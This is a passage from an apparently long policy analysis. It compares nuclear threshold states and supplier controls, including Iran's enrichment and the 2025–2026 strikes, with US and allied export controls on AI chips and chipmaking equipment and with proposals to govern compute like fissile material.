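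The disagreement probably comes more from Fuhrmann's separation of restrained states from racing ones than from which countries each study counts as latent, since Mehta and Whitlark count 31 and Fuhrmann counts 33. If six restrained states each gained 10 percent on some measure and four racing states each lost 20 percent, the average for all ten would be a loss of 2 percent, even though most of them gained. The studies also measure different things, and a state can win a rival's vote at the United Nations while another government imposes sanctions on it. Earlier work by Fuhrmann and Tkach, like that of Mehta and Whitlark, suggested that latent states start more conflicts, which might cancel out some of the safety they gain.

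Both studies find that latency is dangerous for a state that others think is heading for a bomb. The evidence that restraint makes a state more secure is weaker. Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, accepts that latent states seem to get some deterrence, but he calls latency a "slippery" concept in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024).

### Why nobody bombs Gronau

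Germany enriches uranium at Gronau, although it closed its last power reactors in 2023. No government treats this as an emergency. Governments have responded very differently to Iran's enrichment plants, and little of the difference is due to the technology.

| State | Sensitive plants | Inspection | Response abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Enrichment; large reprocessing plant due to start in 2027 | Full-scope safeguards and Additional Protocol | American consent to reprocessing since 1988 |
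| Germany | Enrichment, through a company with British, Dutch and German owners | Full-scope safeguards and Additional Protocol | Little concern |
| Brazil | Enrichment, with centrifuges the navy developed | Full-scope safeguards and joint inspection with Argentina, but no Additional Protocol | A dispute over inspectors' access in 2004 |
| Iran | Enrichment, up to 60 percent before the 2025 strikes | Full-scope safeguards that Iran has largely stopped applying | Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes |

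Japan and Germany have American protection and accept broad inspections. Germany would also find it hard to misuse its enrichment plant without its British and Dutch partners noticing. Brazil has neither a comparable guarantee nor an Additional Protocol, and its officials saw political value in latency. According to a secret Brazilian document from 1978, quoted by Fuhrmann, latency "increases the political, economic bargaining power of the country". But Brazil has no enemy that fears a Brazilian bomb, and its old rival Argentina inspects its plants. Iran hid nuclear sites and worked on weapon design until 2003, and Israel regarded an Iranian bomb as a threat to its existence.

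### Iran moves back from the threshold, then returns

In July 2006, three months after Iran announced its first success in enriching uranium, the UN Security Council demanded that it stop. The Council imposed sanctions in December, but Iran kept adding centrifuges. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was secretly building another enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow.

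The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran and six major powers agreed in July 2015, let Iran keep an enrichment industry but made it smaller and easier to monitor. For ten years Iran would enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges. For 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas. It also accepted wider inspections. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. Iran already had the technology by 2015, so refusing to sell it equipment could not have lengthened its breakout time as this bargain did.

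President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began exceeding its limits a year later. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That April it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, for which it had no convincing civilian need.

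American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22.

The attacks on Iran count against the view that restraint protects latent states. By the best American estimate, Iran had stopped short of a bomb for more than twenty years. Its former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani had predicted that once Iran mastered the fuel cycle, attacking it "would be foolhardy". Fuhrmann can reply that Iran failed to convince others of its restraint, and its 60 percent enriched uranium supports him. But if restraint protects a state only when its rivals are convinced of it, the theory is hard to apply in advance, because the state can learn whether they are convinced only from whether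 they attack.

### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the attacks began. At 60 percent, that stockpile would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, between ten and eleven times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. In February 2026 ThePrint reported that the agency and Western governments believed most of the stockpile was still intact. Diplomats said that much of the most highly enriched uranium had been in tunnels at Isfahan, which seemed to have escaped destruction.

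Inspectors have not been able to check. In the first months after the strikes, they visited nearly all the undamaged sites at least once but none of the bombed ones, according to Newsday. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The war ended in June with a memorandum. The draft that American officials read to reporters required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium (Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026)). No full nuclear agreement has followed, and on November 12 Trump said the United States did not need one (Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026)). Iran refuses to send the uranium abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

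Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the Bushehr power plant was the only nuclear site inspectors visited in Iran in the quarter before the IAEA board met in November. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Satellite images show regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels.

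The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating. They probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, but left outsiders without the information needed to estimate it. Before June 2025, inspectors knew roughly how much uranium Iran had and where it was. By December 2026, inspectors had not verified the stock for about a year and a half, and nobody outside Iran could reliably count its remaining centrifuges.

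### Seoul and Riyadh ask for enrichment

South Korea has a large nuclear power industry and accepts the Additional Protocol. It cannot enrich or reprocess American-supplied material without American consent. Washington refused to give that consent in advance in the two countries' 2015 agreement, although Japan has had advance consent for reprocessing since 1988. The refusal came after President Park's weapons project in the 1970s and an experiment in 2000 in which South Korean scientists enriched a tiny amount of uranium without telling the IAEA.

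American policy then softened. After a summit in October 2025, Washington said it would support a process leading to peaceful enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Formal talks on this and other summit agreements, including nuclear-powered submarines, opened on June 2, 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). Later that month Eliot Kang, a former American nonproliferation official, warned that South Korean talk of nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Because so many South Koreans support building a national bomb, some neighboring countries would see even a plant built only for fuel as a hedge.

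Saudi Arabia has no power reactors, but the United States signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with it on July 22, 2026. The agreement opens a possible path to enrichment in the kingdom if a two-year joint study finds it commercially viable. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement does not require an Additional Protocol. It relies on bilateral safeguards that apply only to the facilities it covers. Other Saudi plants could fall outside these extra checks, though Saudi Arabia's ordinary IAEA safeguards would still apply to them.

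The day after the signing, Trump said the deal would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have established relations with Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition. AGSI expected the agreement to take effect in December 2026 but thought the new Congress could still obstruct it. *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (de Guzman, 2026) notes that critics fear the deal could start an arms race in the Middle East. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman gave them some reason for this fear in 2018, when he said that Saudi Arabia would quickly follow if Iran built a bomb.

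One concession also makes the next harder to refuse. Within days of the signing, The Korea Times' editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) used the Saudi terms to argue for South Korean enrichment. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with Washington, but that agreement lets it ask for new terms if another state in the region gets better ones. Meanwhile, Washington had been demanding that Iran give up enrichment altogether, but by October 2026 it was no longer clear whether that was still the US position, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026).

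American policy now seems to depend more on which country wants the technology than on a general rule about it. This makes some sense, because Fuhrmann's results suggest that a state's intentions matter at least as much as its plants. But an enrichment plant can outlast the alliance or ruler that made it acceptable.

### What suppliers can do after the threshold

Supply controls work best on a state that still needs a plant, its components or people who know how to run it. Once the plant works and the state has its own engineers and uranium, suppliers have much less to withhold. The state can then decide how far to enrich, or whether to divert plutonium, without needing an export license.

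Suppliers still have some influence. They can refuse replacement parts and better machines, which limits how fast the plant grows. They can also threaten to cut off reactor fuel and other civilian trade, which matters a great deal to South Korea and much less to Iran. But governments mostly have to rely on inspections, security guarantees, sanctions or force.

Military force can make export controls useful again. If Iran wants to replace its destroyed plants, it will again need equipment that suppliers can try to block. But suppliers cannot take away the uranium it has already enriched or what its engineers have learned since the 1980s.

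A determined state can also reach the threshold without openly breaking the rules. The NPT allows its members to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel under safeguards, and Whitlark and Mehta (2019) suggest that latency may spread for that reason. As suppliers get stricter about the bomb itself, stopping at a civilian plant becomes more attractive.

### Success or postponed failure

The first argument for calling threshold states a success is that 23 countries had sensitive nuclear plants and never built a weapon. Japan, for example, has been able to separate plutonium since 1977. A state without warheads cannot fire one by mistake or lose one to a coup, and it can change course more easily than a state with an arsenal and a military command built around it. If supply controls kept other states from reaching the threshold, and politics stopped most of those that reached it from building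 a weapon, the combination worked as its supporters hoped.

The opposing case is that these states have only postponed the decision to build a bomb and have kept the means to do it. India produced its first plutonium in 1964 and exploded a device ten years later. It is therefore no longer counted among the states that stopped short, and looking only at those that remain makes the threshold seem safer than it is. A government's intentions can also change much faster than suppliers or inspectors can respond. Fear that Iran might build a bomb has already helped to cause two rounds of war against it.

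Small differences in yearly risk have large effects over time. Suppose ten states are at the threshold, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of building a bomb in any year. The chance that all ten hold back for twenty years is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. If the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 82 percent. Nobody can measure the real risk well enough to tell whether it is closer to 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The risks also aren't independent, because a bomb in Iran would make one in Saudi Arabia more likely.

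Supply controls can reasonably count as a success when a state stays at the threshold under inspection and others would have enough warning to react if it moved toward a bomb. Japan meets that standard today. Iran did not fully meet it even before the 2025 strikes, because its breakout time had shrunk to days. It is further from meeting it now because inspectors cannot find its uranium.

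## How the controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines work

China still depends on foreign suppliers for the chips that train and run the most capable AI models, though its own industry is working to catch up. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of these chips and the machines that make them, and has pressed its allies to do the same. It has rewritten the rules several times, sometimes to close gaps and at other times to let sales resume.

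### From lithography machine to data center

Chip factories print circuit patterns on silicon with lithography equipment, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* names the Dutch company ASML as the only maker of the latest EUV machines. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses these machines, along with many American and Japanese tools, to make processors that other companies design. The most important of those companies for AI is Nvidia, in California. Each processor then goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to avoid delays in processing. Data center operators install the finished chips by the thousand and often rent them out over the internet.

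| Step | Main supplier | Rough share | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100 percent | None |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90 percent | Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | More than half | Samsung, Micron |
| AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | 80 to 90 percent | AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei |

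These shares, except ASML's, are rough industry estimates from 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's may have fallen since then because some of its largest customers now design their own chips. The steps also depend on one another. A buyer that Nvidia turns away can try AMD, but TSMC makes AMD's best chips too, and it cannot make them without ASML's machines.

The United States leads in chip design and in several kinds of chipmaking tool, but other countries hold the remaining chokepoints. CSIS cites an estimate that the inputs to a typical chip cross borders about 70 times before the finished chip reaches the customer. The United States could therefore do little unless its allies cooperated or its own law applied to goods made abroad, and it has tried both approaches.

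### The rule of October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), without asking for public comment beforehand. It took effect in stages between October 7 and October 21. Exporters needed a license to send China the most powerful AI chips or computers containing them, and officials would deny these applications by default. Exporters also needed a license for certain chipmaking machines and for many less powerful items bound for a Chinese supercomputer.

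The rule also required American citizens and companies to get a license before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even if the goods involved had no American content. According to CSIS, "advanced" meant processors of the 16-nanometer generation or better and the denser kinds of memory. American engineers working in Chinese chip plants had to stop or get permission.

Earlier American controls mostly applied when an exporter knew a particular buyer would misuse the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that this no longer worked because the Chinese government was deliberately removing the barriers between civilian and military industry, so a seller could not tell where a chip would end up. The bureau therefore restricted sales to the whole country. A buyer of nuclear equipment can usually qualify by accepting inspections, but the 2022 rule gave Chinese companies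 no comparable way to qualify for AI chips.

### Two chips on either side of the line

To decide whether a chip needs a license, exporters calculate its total processing performance. They multiply the number of operations it can carry out each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts different chips on the same scale. The main threshold is 4,800.

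Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. In response, Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100, left the processors unchanged, and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. CSIS reports that American officials found these chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

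*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the revision published in the Federal Register on October 25, removed the connection-speed test and added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without the density measure, a company could have avoided the threshold by splitting one large chip into several small ones. According to Export Compliance Daily, the lower limits cover a chip scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 if its density is at least 1.6, and one scoring 1,600 or more if its density is at least 3.2.

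| Nvidia chip | Score | Performance density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

The H20 falls 32 points short of the 2,400 limit, and it is not dense enough for the 1,600 limit to apply. Any published threshold encourages chipmakers to design just below it. The score also leaves out memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Faster memory helps a good deal when a chip is running a finished model, because the chip often spends much of its time waiting for data. A buyer can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls are based on the assumption that officials can prevent this, but provide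 no means of doing so.

### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over some goods made entirely abroad. The rule applies if the goods are the direct product of American technology or software, or if they come from a plant or machine that is itself such a product. The United States used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In October 2022 it added two versions, for AI chips and supercomputers, and extended the existing one for 28 Chinese organizations on its Entity List, a register of foreign buyers subject to special restrictions.

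Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, which makes it in Taiwan. The chip never enters the United States, but the factory uses American tools, so TSMC needs an American license to deliver the chip if it is over the threshold. TSMC has a strong reason to comply, because the United States could cut off its supply of tools, spare parts and design software.

A manufacturer may not know exactly what a customer's chip is for, so in January 2025 the United States told manufacturers to presume that certain advanced processors were restricted AI chips unless the designer was an approved company or the manufacturer could show otherwise. This shifted some of the checking from licensing officers to manufacturers such as TSMC.

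On December 2, 2024, the United States extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contained any American chip. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies to the Entity List. The rule counted any chip made with American tools as American, a definition that CSIS concludes took in "effectively all chips on earth". But the United States exempted machines shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that it trusted to run their own controls. Threatening to withdraw that exemption is one of the main ways it influences those countries.

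### Bringing in the Netherlands and Japan

Chinese factories could have replaced many American machines with Dutch or Japanese ones. In January 2023 the United States reportedly reached an agreement with the Dutch and Japanese governments, though none of the three published its terms. Those two governments then wrote separate national rules.

Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment that March and put them into effect in July under a trade law from 1949. The list covers tools for cleaning, coating and etching silicon as well as lithography, so it affects companies such as Tokyo Electron.

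The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 by not granting an export license, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, confirms that ASML has never shipped one there. A Dutch regulation issued in June 2023 and effective that September extended licensing to ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These use light of a longer wavelength than EUV, but a factory can still print fine patterns with them by exposing each layer several times, though this takes more work and produces more defective chips. In October 2023 the United States restricted exports of two older DUV models for use in advanced Chinese plants. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models in September 2024, which preserved its authority over Dutch exports but left the US policy largely unchanged.

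The allied rules are narrower than the American ones. The Dutch and Japanese lists do not name China, and CSIS finds that no ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. It also finds that allies generally had the legal power to control more equipment than they did, so the gaps were partly their choice. China gave them reasons for caution, as when its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that following Washington "will not be without consequences".

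Servicing is the other main gap. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates, often from the manufacturer's own engineers, so suppliers keep an influence after delivery that sellers of nuclear equipment often lacked. A ban on new sales does not stop Chinese factories from using the machines they already have. A ban on servicing would make those machines less reliable and eventually stop some of them, but it would also give Chinese companies a strong reason to learn to do the repairs themselves.

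### Why there is no suppliers' group for chips

In the 2022 rule, the United States promised to replace its controls on AI chips with multilateral ones if a suitable group adopted them. The obvious candidate was the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom. Its members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do for nuclear exports.

Wassenaar has not been able to coordinate the chip controls. It decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any decision. CSIS estimates that adding an item to its control list can take up to three years even in favorable conditions, longer than Nvidia usually takes to introduce a new generation of chips. Its founding document also rules out measures directed against any state or group of states, while the chip controls mainly target China. Taiwan, where most of the chips are made, is not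 a member.

Some members have tried to get around this by agreeing on common controls without Russia, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". But the approach is informal, and each government still decides what to license. The chip controls therefore depend much more on one government than the nuclear controls do. The US government can change them in weeks, which suits a fast-moving technology, but it can also relax them without asking its partners.

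### The worldwide rule that never applied

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to extend licensing to the whole world. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, about 18 close allies could have bought AI chips freely. Most other countries would have faced limits, often about 50,000 H100s each over three years, unless the data center's owner met American security conditions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained barred. The rule also covered the trained parameters, or weights, of the most capable models, though not open weights.

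The rule was meant partly to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries and partly to keep the largest data centers in the United States and allied states. But it treated partners such as India, Poland and Switzerland as second-class customers, and they and the chip industry objected. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts were still valid.

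### Selling the H20, then the H200

American policy on sales to China changed direction more than once in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license because of its fast memory and connections, although its score was below the threshold. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licenses, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

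In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same processing score, which is more than six times the H20's. The 2022 rule would have blocked its sale almost automatically. In January 2026 the government replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips scoring below 21,000, as long as their memory was not too fast. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score about 36,000 or more, so they remained above the limit.

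The reversals seem to have led to few sales lately. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although it still made $2.4 billion in one quarter from less advanced chips in China. The reversals may have mattered more as a precedent, because they showed that a president could change the export limits substantially without a new law, and that a restriction justified on security grounds could become part of a commercial bargain.

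### Chips that never reach China

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one in Malaysia or elsewhere. Because the chip stays outside China, renting it often required no license until recently. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, addressed this practice.

Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company's ultimate parent determines where it is based, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Officials will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers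 or social media users see.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million points of total processing performance. That is about 758 H200 chips, which score 15,824 each, or about 333 Blackwell chips that score 36,000 each. Large training runs use tens of thousands of chips, so the limit catches almost any serious attempt to train a leading model. An operator also has to add together data centers that are linked to share work. This makes it hard to avoid the limit by splitting a training run among several sites, because the sites would need those links. Running a finished model is easier to divide among unconnected sites, so that use may be harder to control.

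The rule also applies when a data center takes on Chinese customers after it has bought its chips. Operators that already supplied such customers above the limit must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's statements about whether these earlier arrangements were legal are open to challenge, so companies may well contest them.

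Exporters also need a license to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the US government considers high risks for diversion, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting conditions. The same document finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, the previous administration's plan for sharing out chips, but kept the legal authority behind it, which is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

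### From weapons to a lead in AI

In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by writing that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also wrote that China's ability to make advanced chips at home would be contrary to American interests. Preventing China from making these chips is a much broader aim than keeping particular chips away from its military, because a chip factory mostly serves civilian customers.

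Other officials said more directly that they wanted to stay ahead. Three weeks before the rule came out, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, called for as large a lead as possible in such technologies. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said of China and AI, "No way are we going to let them catch up."

The second Trump administration added a commercial aim. Officials defended the H20 sales partly by arguing that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would have less reason to switch to Huawei's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November rule, also combines security with a commitment to promoting "the global adoption of American technology". But the rule itself is meant to make it harder for companies from China and other countries of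 concern to train advanced models, whether or not they work for the military.

These aims can conflict. Selling H200s to China's AI companies makes little sense if the purpose is to slow them down, but cutting them off completely would undermine the aim of keeping them dependent on American suppliers. A government that wants both has to find a chip that Chinese companies will buy but that won't help them much, and it has to keep revising that choice as the technology improves.

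### What Congress was weighing in December 2026

Members of Congress from both parties have been trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach three bills. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills had a good chance of becoming law, though neither chamber had yet voted on the final text.

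The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also addresses remote access. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sold abroad.

The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies directly. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators replaced the ban with a requirement for American permission.

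*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of the company's sales are at risk. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from nearly a third the year before. It is well placed to bear the loss, with record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter alone, but the Dutch government also objects on principle. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He was working with the European Commission on a response and preparing for the bill to pass.

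## Whether AI chips can be controlled like fissile material

Congress and the Dutch government disagree partly about whether the chip controls are more like controls on bomb material or an embargo on a rival. An ally that sells chipmaking machines is being reckless under the first description, while under the second the United States is asking its allies to give up sales for an American contest. Writers on AI policy have defended both descriptions, and others think the nuclear comparison does more harm than good.

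### Treating chips like enriched uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a model's ability depends heavily on compute, much as a nuclear weapon's yield depends on the amount of fissile material in it. They cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard tests.

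Under the plan, a seller would need a license naming the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Inspectors would visit data centers, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. Officials would also verify the disposal of chips that owners declared obsolete. Unlike uranium, a chip can estimate its own location, accurately enough to identify the country, from the time signals take to reach known landmarks. It can then disable itself if it is in the wrong country.

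The three authors mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and "small pariah states". They expect the superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one of them lasting dominance, and do not expect export controls to restrain China. They would also urge China to guard its own chips, as the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their comparison with uranium therefore supports a different policy from the present one, whose main target is China. They are not entirely consistent, since their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China.

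*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the NPT's rule that exporters must require safeguards. An international AI agency would set standards for training the most powerful models, and members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met those standards. Members would first give each chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. Later they would audit suppliers at random and require security features on the chips. They would not cut off countries outside the agreement until the last phase.

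Belfield thinks AI chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips also go out of date so quickly that a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chipmaking, and that countries might resent it as they resent the NPT's division between haves and have-nots. China might see it as hostile, although, unlike the 2022 American rule, it would give China a way to qualify for chips. The proposal also depends on the best models needing more and more compute. If developers found much more efficient methods, or could spread training across many small sites, access to advanced chips would be a weaker incentive to join.

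### Why critics reject the comparison

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn think this is true of fissile material but not of chips, because smugglers already bring advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed.

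Horowitz and Kahn's claim that nuclear technology depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials" is doubtful. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes uranium sources and nuclear facilities as more decentralized than chip production. If Kemp is right, nearly every state could also build a simple centrifuge. No country can yet make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, so for now chips are probably easier to withhold than the means of making bomb material. Horowitz and Kahn's claim that this advantage is temporary is better supported.

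They also argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude weapon changes how other states treat its owner. AI has no comparable threshold, except perhaps if someone builds a superintelligence that gives its owner a lasting lead. A somewhat better model is usually just somewhat more useful. Nuclear suppliers can therefore try to prevent a specific event, a state getting its first weapon, while a government that restricts chips has to decide how far behind it wants its rival to be.

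*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that nuclear technology has a line between civilian and military use that AI lacks. A country can run reactors on imported fuel without enriching or reprocessing anything, but the same AI system might help a chemist design a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent. The paper draws the nuclear line too sharply, since Germany enriches uranium for civilian fuel and Japan has reprocessed fuel for civilian use. Still, an inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5 percent or 90 percent, but can't tell from measuring a chip what its owner plans to do with it.

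Klyman and Piliero also stress that private companies lead AI development. In 2023 companies built 51 notable models and governments built two. Once a developer releases a model openly, little can stop it from spreading. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares this with American export controls on strong encryption, which the government had largely abandoned by 2000 because people could copy the software at almost no cost. The precedent fits trained models well but not chips, which nobody can download. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control compute, but they doubt that doing so will keep finished models from spreading. They would put more effort into agreements on conduct, such as limits on using AI in influence operations.

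*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to discover why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. One of the works contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible two decades later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The present chip controls must look much more like the Baruch Plan than the NPT to the Chinese government.

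### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, look for lessons in CoCom, which restricted Western technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until 1994. Like the chip controls, CoCom targeted a rival superpower and covered many goods with civilian uses. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), they conclude that such controls leak, cause quarrels among allies, and tend to expand.

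CoCom's members wanted to restrict only trade in military technology, but it was hard to separate from other trade. A 1976 report for the Pentagon argued that know-how mattered more than finished products, and that even commercial computers would help prepare Soviet society to use advanced technology. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, partly in trucks built at a factory with Western equipment, Washington pressed its allies to restrict ordinary personal computers. A longer list of restricted goods is harder to enforce and gives allies more reason to cheat.

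American chip controls expanded in a similar way in 2023 and 2024. Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington cannot use compute as a chokepoint without controlling more and more of the digital economy. But the H20 and H200 decisions show that a president can also loosen the controls to get something in return.

The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of technology despite CoCom. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal it. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, and investigators traced the propellers to milling machines sold by Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway. Toshiba had earlier refused to sell, but agreed after learning that French companies were supplying similar equipment. Gheorghe describes the same kind of undercutting among nuclear suppliers.

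It is harder to say how much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. In 1978, however, the official who ran the department's export controls had put the lead in electronics at 2–5 years, and thought the controls had contributed to it. These estimates are too far apart to support a precise conclusion. Even if the lead shrank, it might have shrunk faster without controls.

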